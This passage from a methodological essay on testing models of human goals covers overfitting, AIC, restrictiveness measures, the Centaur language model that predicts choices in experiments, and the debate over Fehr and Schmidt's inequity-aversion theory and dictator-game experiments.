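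Peter Lipton pointed out that a scientist who knows the result her theory has to reach may fudge the theory to fit, without noticing how strained it has become. A scientist who does not know the result cannot do this. For example, chemists once thought that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, the theory's defenders proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. A reader who could judge for herself how strained a theory is would not need to know whether it was built around the result, but Lipton thought that scientists judge this imperfectly.

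In research on goals, readers also rarely know how many objectives a researcher tried and dropped. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits like nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some were likely to look significant by chance. The same would happen to an economist who tried adding 20 different motives to a model, one at a time. If none were real, and each had a 5 per cent chance of seeming to improve the model, the chance that at least one would seem to is 64 per cent. An economist who tested only one motive, named in advance, would have a 5 per cent chance of being misled.

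### The price of two more objectives

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the problem with accommodation is overfitting. Every set of choices contains accidents, such as a participant misreading a number or pressing the wrong key. A flexible enough formula will match these accidents, which improves its fit, but they won't recur in new data.

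Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator forms hers after seeing all of it. If we know nothing else, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit. If we know both theories and can work out how much each overfits, knowing that Penny predicted data Annie had already seen gives us no further evidence. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when researchers do not guard against overfitting.

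One common guard is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters and L is the probability of the data under the model's best-fitting parameters. A lower score is better.

Suppose an economist records 200 choices between two ways of dividing money. Her simple model has one parameter, the weight on the other person's money, and has a log-likelihood (ln L) of −68. She then adds a dislike of inequality and a wish to look fair, each with its own parameter, and ln L rises to −66.5.

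| Model | k | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other person | 1 | −68 | 2 + 136 = 138 |
| The same, plus two more objectives | 3 | −66.5 | 6 + 133 = 139 |

The larger model fits better, making the data about 4.5 times (e^1.5) as probable, but AIC implies that it will predict new data slightly less well.

Tuning a parameter raises ln L by about a half on average even when the parameter represents nothing real, because the best value partly fits accidents in the data. On new data of the same size, that value lowers ln L by about a half. Each tuned parameter therefore makes ln L about 1 higher on the original data than on new data. On 200 new choices, the economist should expect about −69 from the simple model and −69.5 from the larger one. Adding the two extra objectives raised ln L by 1.5, but it would have raised it by about 1 even if nobody had either motive.

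A one-point difference in AIC is small and does not show that people are indifferent to inequality or to how they look. These motives may be real but too weak to detect with 200 choices. If ln L had risen to −65.5, the larger model's AIC would have been 137, lower than the smaller model's.

AIC adds the same penalty for every parameter, although some make a model much more flexible than others. It also counts only the parameters in the finished model, so if an economist tried 20 motives and kept the best, AIC would add no penalty for the other 19.

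### Ninety-nine choices out of a hundred

Prospect theory can fit choices it has been tuned to much better than it predicts new ones. Berg and Gigerenzer describe a comparison by Brandstätter and colleagues, who used 100 pairs of gambles and counted how often each model picked the gamble that most participants had chosen. Random guessing would match about 50. Prospect theory matched 99 when its five parameters were tuned to these choices, but only 75 when it used the values that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated from other data in 1992. The priority heuristic, which compares gambles one feature at a time and has no parameters to tune, matched 85.

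Berg and Gigerenzer conclude that prospect theory overfits. They add that when one gamble in a pair is worth more than twice as much as the other on average, prospect theory predicts no better than choosing the higher average. When the averages were closer, the priority heuristic predicted choices far better than prospect theory did.

The fall from 99 to 75 may also have another cause. Five parameters can fit some chance choices out of 100, but 24 seems a lot. The values from 1992 came from different people choosing between different gambles, so they may have been wrong for this group even if the theory was right. A researcher could separate the two causes by tuning the parameters on half the pairs and predicting the other half. Overfitting would still hurt the predictions, but differences between the two groups of people would not.

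The heuristic's lead is also less secure than it looks. Since it was wrong on 15 pairs and prospect theory on 25, they must have disagreed on somewhere between 10 and 40 pairs. Only those pairs can show which is better, so the result depends on which ones happened to be in the set. When Glöckner and Betsch later chose problems that could distinguish the two, prospect theory did better. And although the heuristic has no free parameters, its inventors chose the order in which people compare the features and the cut-off of one tenth, and data they had already seen could have influenced those choices.

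### How much else would the model have fitted?

We can also judge a match by how easily the model would have matched different choices. For tests of whether choices are consistent, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed simulating people who choose at random and counting how many fail the test. Andreoni and Miller ran simulations of this kind.

Reinhard Selten's score combines this idea with the result of the test. It is the share of real people whose choices fit the theory minus the share of all possible choices that would fit it. A theory that allows every possible choice scores zero, because both shares are 100 per cent. About 90 per cent of Andreoni and Miller's students passed, compared with between 5 and 22 per cent of random choosers, depending on the number of problems. The theory that the students were maximising something therefore scores between 0.68 and 0.85.

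Selten's measure counts only perfect matches, which makes it misleading for many models. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) compares two models of how people value a pair of options. One allows any values as long as the second is higher than the first. The other divides the possible pairs of values into a grid and allows half the squares. Selten's measure treats them as equally restrictive, but only the first describes a real regularity. If the allowed squares were tiny and scattered, the second model would come very close to fitting any data.

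Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, therefore measure how *nearly* a model can fit data that people might have produced but did not. They call the result restrictiveness, and report it together with completeness, a measure that Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, had introduced earlier. Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that the model delivers:

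completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

The lowest possible error matters because some things are harder to predict than others. Being right 55 per cent of the time would be impressive when predicting the stock market but terrible when predicting the movement of the earth.

In one application, participants stated the certain amount of money they valued as much as each of 25 gambles. The naive prediction, each gamble's average payout, had an average squared error of 98.32. Prospect theory reduced this to 63.75. No rule that used only the prizes and their probabilities could have done better than about 61.87, so prospect theory achieved 34.57 of a possible reduction of about 36.45, making it 95 per cent complete. The best model that Fudenberg and colleagues tested of how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24 per cent complete.

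Prospect theory does not predict individuals well, despite its completeness of 95 per cent. Its typical error, the square root of 63.75, is about 8, compared with 9.9 for the naive guess. Different people value the same gamble differently, but a formula that contains only prizes and probabilities predicts the same value for everyone.

To measure restrictiveness, Fudenberg and colleagues generated 100 artificial sets of valuations, which were random except that a clearly better gamble never had a lower value than a worse one. They then fitted prospect theory to each set and compared its error with that of the naive guess. On average, the theory removed 71 per cent of the naive guess's error, even though no real people had produced the valuations. The remaining 29 per cent gives a restrictiveness of 0.29.

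They repeated this for simpler versions of the theory, which leave out either the curve that converts money into value or part of the formula that distorts probabilities.

| What the version can adjust | Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of money only | 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Value of money and one feature of the probability weights | 2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Two features of the probability weights | 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
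| All three | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The two versions with two parameters show why counting parameters is not enough. The one that adjusts only the probability weights fits the real data better and would have fitted less of the artificial data. Letting it also adjust the value of money raises completeness by 0.04 but cuts restrictiveness by 0.20. That loss outweighs the gain if the aim is to learn how people judge risks, though the change may be worthwhile for someone who only wants slightly better forecasts.

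Restrictiveness depends on what the researcher counts as conceivable behaviour. When Fudenberg and colleagues made small changes to how they generated the artificial data, the full theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. It was 0.50 for gambles with three possible prizes instead of two.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, objects that these measures allow a theory's parameters to be chosen after the data are seen, although economists who use prospect theory already have a fair idea of which values are plausible. Einsiedler drew values at random from the range earlier studies suggested and used them, without any tuning, to predict valuations from the same experiment. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to results worse than they expected,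 kept 3 per cent, so nearly all of its success had come from tuning. Expected utility theory kept 85 per cent, but Fudenberg and colleagues put its fitted completeness at only 0.18.

Einsiedler also found that the formulas alone rule out little conceivable behaviour, but that limiting the parameters to plausible values rules out most of what the formulas allow. A theory that looks too flexible to test may therefore be quite testable if its users commit to the parameter values they already believe are right. Critics have urged users of the best-known model of inequality aversion to do this.

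### A model that predicts choices without a goal

Predicting people's choices well is not enough to confirm an account of what they want, because one of the best predictive models contains no such account. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama, Meta's language model, on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, takes the instructions and a participant's choices so far as input and gives a probability to each possible next choice, although nobody specified what the participants were trying to achieve.

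Binz and colleagues scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the participant did. A lower score is better. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised models from psychology, including a version of prospect theory.

| Test | Centaur | Specialised models | Original Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
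| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Familiar kind of task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Logical reasoning, which was not in the training data | 1.65 | – | 1.92 |

A score of 0.44 means that the model gave the participant's actual choice a typical probability of 64 per cent, and a score of 0.56 means 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The predictions are out-of-sample, so overfitting to particular participants cannot explain their accuracy. In the task with three options, the specialised model did only a little better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

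The comparison was not entirely even, because Centaur could adjust to each participant by reading that person's earlier choices, while each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody. Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Centaur beat specialised models even without a description of the task, and on some other tasks it did worse than them when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

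In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. In one test they removed the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not really understand instructions.

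The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because Centaur was meant to predict the participant's choices, and the transcript showed that the participant was not choosing J every time. Another test gives better evidence. When everything except the sequence of choices was removed, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. Its input no longer showed what the choices were about, so its success there cannot have depended on what the participants wanted. However, it did better on every task with the full transcript, so it was also using some information about the task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the work had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted Centaur's broader programme.

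In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make a different objection, which better predictions could not answer. They think Centaur could learn to match almost any data with some regularity, even data from people whose memories of events became clearer over time, which no serious theory of memory allows. Llama has 70 billion parameters, and even the small part that Binz and colleagues trained has about 100 million, roughly ten for every choice in the data.

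This objection about restrictiveness applies to the training method, but it applies less to the finished model, whose parameters are fixed. As with prospect theory, the fixed version rules out far more than the formula does. In one experiment, participants had to guess the moves of either other people or an artificial player. Centaur, like the participants, was much better at guessing people's moves. It guessed 64 per cent of them correctly, compared with 35 per cent of the artificial player's.

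Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, say that nobody has put Centaur through severe tests, and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. Even if Centaur passed such tests, they argue, it might not teach psychologists anything, because "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation". Anyone who replies, following Friedman, that the purpose of a model is to predict would have to prefer Centaur to models that maximise an objective wherever Centaur predicts better, and give up whatever those models seemed to show about people's goals.

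Binz and colleagues see Centaur partly as a tool for finding explanations. In one example, participants read four experts' ratings of two products and chose a product. The language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. This rule had an AIC of 181.7, far worse than Centaur's 72.5. Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule, which blends the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability, had an AIC of 71.7.

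Binz and colleagues revised the rule after looking at the choices it had to match, so the revised rule is an accommodation, and AIC does not correct for this. The rule needs a test on new participants. If it passes, it will show how people combine experts' opinions. Binz and colleagues could tell from the experiment's instructions, without Centaur, that participants were trying to pick the better product.

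## A disputed case: dislike of inequality as an added objective

Economists have argued about dislike of inequality more thoroughly than about most added objectives. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) built it into a single formula that they hoped would explain several very different experiments. Critics accused them of choosing the formula's parameters to fit results they already knew. A later experiment, in which the same people played several games, provided evidence on some of the critics' claims.

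### Fair in bargaining, selfish in markets

People usually make fair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Across the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. The pattern was similar in Indonesia when players divided a sum worth three months' income.

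This fairness disappears when there is competition. In 1991 Alvin Roth and colleagues published an experiment in which nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only the highest. In each of the four countries where they ran it, the responder was getting all the money after five or six rounds. When Werner Güth and colleagues instead had several responders compete for one proposer's offer, by the fifth round 71 per cent of the responders were willing to accept nothing.

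Groups show a similar contrast. In a public goods game, each member decides how much of her money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and shares out equally. Across experiments with 1,042 participants, 73 per cent put in nothing in the last round. But when Fehr and Simon Gächter let members pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80 per cent put in everything. Most of the same people had put in little or nothing when they could not do this.

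Self-interest fits behaviour in the markets and in the public goods game without punishment, but not in the other two games. Fehr and Schmidt (2009) recalled in *On Inequity Aversion* that researchers at the time often explained each surprising result by altruism, spite or a norm, which did little to explain any other experiment. Fehr and Schmidt wanted one objective to explain behaviour in all the games.

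### Two penalties

For two players, their formula is

U = own money − α × (how far she is behind) − β × (how far she is ahead)

where α is her dislike of having less than the other player and β is her dislike of having more. They assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assumed that β is at least 0 and less than 1, because someone with a β of 1 would throw away £1 just to reduce her lead by £1. They put no upper limit on α. At α = 4, a player who is behind would give up £1 to cost the other player £1.25.

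Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share *s* of the money. If the responder accepts an offer of less than half, she ends up behind by (1−s) − s, or 1−2s, so her score is s − α(1−2s). Rejecting scores zero. She therefore rejects any share below

s = α / (1 + 2α)

At α = 1, this threshold is one third. Out of £10, she rejects £3, which would score 3 − (7 − 3) = −1, and accepts £4, which scores 4 − (6 − 4) = 2. However large α is, she never rejects half.

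If the responder accepts, the proposer's score is (1−s) − β(1−2s), which equals (1−β) + (2β−1)s. When β is above 0.5, her score rises as she offers more, up to half, so she offers half. When β is below 0.5, she offers only as much as she needs to avoid rejection.

In the dictator game the recipient cannot reject the offer, so a penalty proportional to the gap again implies that people give either nothing or half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that about 60 per cent of people in one experiment gave an amount in between, but they kept the proportional penalty because it was simpler than a curved one.

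The formula accounts for Roth's market without change. With more than two players, it averages each penalty over all the others. Suppose the nine proposers are bidding for £10 and the highest offer is £6. A losing proposer gets nothing, while the responder gets £6 and the winner £4, so her score is −α × 10/9, or about −1.11α. If she wins with £6.10 instead, she keeps £3.90, which puts her £2.20 behind the responder and £3.90 ahead of each of the eight losers. Her score is then about 3.90 − 0.24α − 3.47β, which is higher than −1.11α for every β below 1. She cannot prevent inequality by losing, so she outbids the others however much she hates it. They reason the same way, and the responder ends up with all £10.

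Self-interest also predicts this outcome, so the market result is not evidence that bidders dislike inequality. But an economist who adds this objective to explain bargaining can keep it when explaining markets. Fehr and Schmidt suggested a variant that would test the objective itself. The responder could accept any of the offers, and the chosen proposer could then withdraw, leaving everyone with nothing. Selfish or simply altruistic proposers would never withdraw, but one who hated getting less than the responder might, so the responder might do better to accept an even split than a higher offer.

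### Four kinds of people

The other games require numbers. Fehr and Schmidt chose values of α and β that roughly matched the offers and rejections in ultimatum games.

| Share of people | α | Smallest share accepted | β | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | Anything | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0.6 | 1/2 |

Even a selfish proposer who knows how often responders accept each offer will offer a third of the money. Ninety per cent of responders accept that, so she makes an average of £6 out of £10. If she offers a quarter, only 60 per cent accept and her average falls to £4.50.

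In a typical public goods game with four members, each £1 in the pot returns 50p to everyone. Putting in £1 therefore costs a member 50p, and the 60 per cent of people in the table with β below 0.5 won't do it. One such free rider is enough to stop the rest of the group from contributing. A member who holds back £1 is 50p better off and closes the gap between herself and the free rider by £1. She also moves £1 ahead of the two remaining contributors, but since she minds being behind at least as much as being ahead, holding back always raises her score. Only about 2.6 per cent of groups (0.4⁴) contain no free rider, so the model implies that almost everyone gives nothing.

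In Fehr and Gächter's game with punishment, each £1 in the pot returned 40p to everyone, and it typically cost 20p to take £1 from another member. People with a high α will pay to punish free riders, because this closes a gap they hate. To be willing to contribute themselves, they also need a β of at least 0.6, because holding back £1 while everyone else contributes saves a member 60p and puts her £1 ahead of the others. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that full cooperation is possible if a group contains one person with α = 4 and β = 0.6, or two with α = 1 and β = 0.6. With the pairs of values in the table, 61 per cent of groups qualify. Cooperation isn't certain in these groups, because giving nothing is also a stable outcome. Fehr and Schmidt thought people would naturally settle on full contributions, which are best for the group and treat everyone alike.

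### What the bargaining data left open

In 2005 the economist Avner Shaked emailed a pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, to more than 300 game theorists. He followed it with a longer critique, *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (Shaked, 2006). By then Google Scholar listed more than 1,200 citations of the original article.

Shaked's most specific complaint was about the 0.6 in the table. Forty per cent of proposers had offered half, which in the model shows only that their β is at least 0.5. Any value from 0.5 up to 1 would fit the ultimatum game equally well. But the model explains cooperation under punishment only if β is at least 0.6, and Güth's market only if β is below 5/6. Fehr and Schmidt already had the results of both experiments when they chose 0.6. According to Shaked, they later admitted that those results had influenced the choice and defended 0.6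 as more plausible than an extreme value such as 0.8.

He also objected to the way the table pairs α with β. The ultimatum data that Fehr and Schmidt used gave separate figures for offers and rejections, so they could not show whether the people who hated being behind also hated being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt first gave the two distributions separately, then paired them in an appendix, where they needed people with high values of both to enforce cooperation. They said other evidence suggested a positive correlation, and admitted that assuming a perfect correlation was unrealistic but made the calculation much simpler.

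If α and β were unrelated, only about 24 per cent of groups, instead of 61 per cent, would meet the conditions for cooperation. Shaked pointed out another gap in the argument. The proof assumes that everyone who does not enforce cooperation is completely selfish, but 30 per cent of the people in the table have α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

Shaked therefore concluded that the two experiments could not count as successes for the model, and that Fehr and Schmidt had at most found parameter values compatible with the results. Worrall makes the same point about data used to set a theory's free parameters, and it seems right here. The value of 0.6 did not have to be chosen very precisely, since any value up to 5/6 would have worked, but the punishment experiment still does not count as an independent test.

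Shaked's other main complaint was about the public goods game without punishment, where 73 per cent of people gave nothing but the model implied that nearly everyone would. Fehr and Schmidt thought the match was reasonable, because many of the others gave very little and some choices may have been random. The model's prediction does fail here, but so does the prediction from self-interest, which is that everyone gives nothing. Adding a dislike of inequality neither helps nor hurts the prediction in this game.

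### The defence

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the research on inequality aversion as a case study to argue that experimental economists should tighten their standards. Fehr and Schmidt answered that the critics had misunderstood their purpose and that they had never claimed bargaining data determined a unique distribution. In 1999 they had written that they only wanted to see whether the model had a chance of fitting several games at once. They had called their test "rather crude" and proposed new experiments to test the model rigorously. They suggested, for example, estimating each person's α and β in one game and using them to predict the same person's behaviour in others.

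They also stressed that the result for Roth's market does not depend on the distribution of α and β, so choosing convenient values could not have produced it. This answers Shaked's broadest charge, that the theory can match a wide range of outcomes only by adjusting its parameters. If proposers in that market had regularly kept half the money, no permitted values of α and β would have made the model fit.

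Binmore and Shaked proposed instead that people bring social norms into the laboratory, and that the way an experimenter presents a game triggers one of them. If the resulting behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, it persists. Otherwise people drift towards an equilibrium as they gain experience. Fehr and Schmidt replied that any division of the money can be an equilibrium in both the ultimatum game and Roth's market. Binmore and Shaked had not listed the norms or said which presentation triggers which, so they could explain every result after the fact. Shaked had made a very similar criticism of Fehr and Schmidt, who now wrote that "A theoretical approach that is consistent with any outcome explains nothing".

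The objection is fair to the proposal as Fehr and Schmidt describe it, but it does not rule out explanations based on norms. Krupka and Weber showed that researchers can measure what people consider appropriate separately from how they behave. The idea of a drift can also be tested, because it implies that cooperation will decline where it is not an equilibrium. Binmore and Shaked's rejoinder, also titled *Experimental Economics*, cites evidence of this decline. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, somewhat fewer than half of inexperienced players defect, but around 90 per cent do so after about ten trials.

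A further dispute concerned three later papers about contracts, in which Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors assumed only two types of people. Sixty per cent were selfish, and the rest had α = 2 and β = 0.6. Binmore and Shaked accused them of changing the parameters whenever new data required it. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had used the same new distribution in all three papers, and had dropped the old one because the games were too tedious to solve with four types.

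In one of these experiments, an employer could either pay a generous wage in advance or promise a voluntary bonus afterwards. The two-type model predicted the average wage exactly and the average effort closely (5.4, compared with an actual 5.2). It predicted an average bonus of 6.2, but the actual average was 10.4. Fehr and Schmidt emphasised instead that bonus contracts do better than advance wages under any distribution of types, as they did in the experiment. They added that they did not consider these results evidence that people are averse to inequality, because the experiments were not designed to distinguish this motive from others.

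They had been similarly cautious about motives in 1999, when they said that α and β might represent a direct dislike of unequal outcomes or be shorthand for people's wish to repay kind and unkind intentions. In an ultimatum experiment by Sally Blount, responders accepted lower offers when they knew that a random device had generated them, which suggests that intentions account for part of α. A realist about motives would have to say that α measures two different things. Someone who wants only to predict ordinary bargaining, where a person always makes the offer, can ignore the difference.

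In a two-page rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked said that neither Fehr and Schmidt nor another pair of defenders had challenged any of their facts, and that the only remaining question was "Is it scientific to proceed like Fehr and Schmidt or is it not?" They agreed that social preferences and norms are real and that economists had neglected them for too long.

### Do the parameters hold up elsewhere?

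The other defenders were Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*. They thought scientists should be sceptical when deciding whether to accept a theory, not when someone proposes it. They considered how Fehr and Schmidt arrived at their parameters less important than whether the parameters hold up in other data, so they collected four sets of estimates to check.

| People | Average α | Average β |
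|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's four types | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Dutch adults, representative sample | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| The same, under 35 with higher education | 1.02 | −0.27 |
| Students making offers in bargaining games | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Students answering those offers | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Students in an experiment on promises and threats | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Students paying for greater equality | 0.95 | 0.34 |

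Eckel and Gintis concluded that most of the estimates were not significantly different from Fehr and Schmidt's averages. The estimates of α are fairly encouraging, since people seem to dislike being behind in all these settings, but the estimates of β are less so. Both Dutch estimates of β are too imprecise to show much, with standard errors of 0.92 and 0.50. The difference in β between students who made offers and those who answered them is harder to reconcile with the model, which treats β as a fixed trait that should not depend on a player's role.

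Eckel and Gintis conceded that experiments designed as strict tests had failed to support the model or its close relatives. They also regretted that the estimates were averages, because the four types are meant to describe how people differ. A population in which everyone mildly dislikes being behind can have the same average α as one in which a few people dislike it intensely.

### The same people in four games

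Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, ran almost exactly the test that Fehr and Schmidt had proposed. They had 72 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, play four games and analysed the 61 whose answers let them calculate both parameters.

They worked out α from the smallest share of £20 that each student would accept in an ultimatum game. A student who accepted £7 but not £6 was presumably indifferent at about £6.50, which gives an α of 0.93. To find β, they asked each student to choose between £20 for herself with nothing for another person, and equal payments, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. If she first chose the equal payments at £11 each, she was indifferent at about £10.50. The unequal option then scored 20 − 20β = 10.5, so her β was 0.475.

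The distribution of α was very close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had chosen. They had put 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent of people in their four groups, and the students' shares were 31, 33, 23 and 13 per cent. This confirms that they had described rejections in ultimatum games well. The distribution of β differed significantly from theirs: 56 per cent of students had a value of 0.5 or above, compared with 40 per cent in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution.

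The correlation between α and β was practically zero (−0.03), which is strong evidence against the pairing of the two that Fehr and Schmidt added to explain cooperation under punishment. Twenty-three of the 61 students also minded being ahead more than being behind, which the model rules out. Fehr and Schmidt could reply that Blanco and colleagues measured β in a game where nobody could respond, and that β might be different in bargaining. Students who demanded more as responders did offer more as proposers. But Blanco and colleagues think this may have been because students who would reject a low offer assume that others would too.

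They then used each student's α and β to predict her other decisions. The public goods game had two players and returned 70p to each for every £1 in the pot, so a student with β below 0.3 should have put in nothing. In the fourth game, a prisoner's dilemma, one player moved first. If the first player cooperated, the second could cooperate too, which gave them £14 each, or defect, which gave the second player £17 and the first £7. Defecting gained the second player £3 but put her £10 ahead of the first, so she should have defected only if her β was below 0.3.

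The table compares how many students should have made each choice with how many did, and then shows whether they were the same students.

| Choice | Should have | Did | Of those who should have | Of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Put nothing in the pot | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first player | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
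| Defect after the other cooperates | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

For the first three choices, the totals are close enough to the model's predictions that Blanco and colleagues could not reject the model. But the students predicted to make a given choice were not significantly more likely to make it than the others. Ten of the 17 who put nothing in the pot had a β high enough to allow them to contribute, and 13 of the 20 predicted to put in nothing did contribute. For the last choice, far more students defected than the model predicts, but those with a low β were more likely to defect.

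Some of these comparisons test the model only loosely. A student with a low β might offer half because she is afraid of rejection, and one with a high β might put nothing in the pot because she expects her partner to do the same. The number of first players who should have cooperated is also based on the assumption that they knew how averse to inequality the others were. Still, the model clearly predicts that a student with β above 0.5 offers half and that one with β below 0.3 puts nothing in the pot, and about half of these students did otherwise.

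Judged only by the totals, the model appears to do well. Fehr and Schmidt's original check used totals of this kind, from different people in different games, so it could not have detected the problem. They have since said that a model can predict aggregate behaviour well even if most individuals depart from it, as the standard theory of prices does. That is a reasonable defence of using the model to forecast average offers, but it does not support the claim that a particular person offered half because she dislikes being ahead.

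Random error could explain part of the mismatch. Blanco and colleagues calculated each parameter from one task and gave the students no practice, whereas Fehr and Schmidt preferred to use the last round of repeated games, when players understand the game better. But the students were not choosing at random, since those who offered more in the ultimatum game were considerably more likely to repay cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and so were those who put more in the pot.

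Twenty of the 61 students followed one of two patterns. Nine offered half, cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma and put at least half their money in the pot, while eleven did none of these things. If the four decisions had been unrelated, only about eight students would have fitted either pattern. Dislike of inequality does not explain the consistent cooperators well. They tended to demand more as responders than other students did, which suggests a high α, but a high α should have made them reluctant to cooperate first and risk ending up behind.

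Blanco and colleagues suggest that these students recognised a norm of cooperating and expecting others to cooperate, which some followed and others broke. This is closer to Binmore and Shaked's explanation than to Fehr and Schmidt's. But Blanco and colleagues, too, proposed their explanation after seeing the choices. Testing it would require using it to predict how the same students behave in a game they have not yet played.

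## Experiments that separate motives behind the same behaviour

Two motives that lead to the same act in one situation may lead to different acts in another. To separate them, an experimenter lists the candidate motives, works out what each implies under some change to the situation, and looks for a change where the implications differ. For example, to test whether a student in an ultimatum game offers half only because she fears rejection, an experimenter can take away the other player's power to reject and see whether the offer falls. Gerber and colleagues used the same method on voters by warning them that their neighbours would be told who had voted.

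### Three changes to the £4 gift

The woman who passed £4 out of £10 may care about the stranger, dislike inequality, want to look fair or be following a norm. With suitable weights, each of these objectives made £4 her best choice. Suppose the experimenter now offers her £9 to leave. If she accepts, the stranger gets nothing and never hears of the game.

Concern for the stranger and dislike of inequality would both make her stay. Under the formula for concern, leaving scores 0 and giving £4 scores 5.10. Under the formula for dislike of inequality, leaving scores 9 − 81/8, or about −1.1, and giving £4 scores 5.5. A purely selfish person would also stay, because she could then keep £10. The norm carried a penalty of £5 for giving less than £4. If it applies only to people who play, leaving is worth 9 to her and giving £4 is worth 6, so she leaves. If she wants to look fair, the stranger's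 opinion is worth £8 to her if she gives £4 and nothing if she gives nothing. She then leaves if escaping judgement is worth more than £5 to her.

Two other changes divide the motives in a similar way.

| Change to the game | Concern for the stranger | Dislike of inequality | Wish to look fair | Obedience to a norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She may leave with £9, and the stranger never hears of the game | Stays and gives | Stays and gives | May leave | Leaves, if the norm binds only players |
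| She may take the stranger's money as well as give | Gives as before | Gives as before | Gives less | Gives less, if the norm only forbids being very mean |
| She learns how her choice affects the stranger only if she asks | Asks | Asks | May not ask | May not ask, if the norm excuses ignorance |

### Paying to leave

Dana, Cain and Dawes ran the first of these experiments in 2006, and *Other-Regarding Preferences* (Cooper and Kagel, 2013) reports the results. Forty people decided how to divide $10 with a stranger. Before any money changed hands, the experimenters offered each of them $9 to leave without the stranger learning of the game. Eleven accepted, including two who had planned to keep the whole $10.

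Neither concern for the stranger nor dislike of inequality can explain why anyone accepted, because a person who wanted $9 for herself could have declined, kept $9 and given the stranger $1. The experimenters then tried a version in which the stranger would receive any gift without learning where it came from. Only 1 person in 24 accepted, compared with 9 of 21 in a repeat of the original version. A wish to look fair explains both results. They weaken the explanation that people were obeying a norm, at least if the norm simply says that people with money should share it, because obeying that norm costs just as much when the stranger knows nothing.

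But it does not explain all giving. Some people still gave in the private version, though less on average, and 29 of the original 40 turned down the $9.

Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012), in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, found a larger effect. When people had to play the dictator game, 74 per cent shared, but fewer than a third did so when they could avoid the game. Raising the payoff for playing mostly brought back the people who shared least. This result also counts against the two motives that concern only who ends up with what, but it does not distinguish a wish to look fair from a norm that applies only to people who play.

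### When taking is allowed

The economist John List made the second change in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007). He gave students at the University of Maryland $5 each, and one member of each pair another $5 to share or keep. Some givers could only give, while others could also take up to $1 of the other student's money, and others up to $5. The last version had the same payoffs as the one that allowed taking up to $5, but both students first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

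| Version | Givers | Share who gave anything | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| May take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
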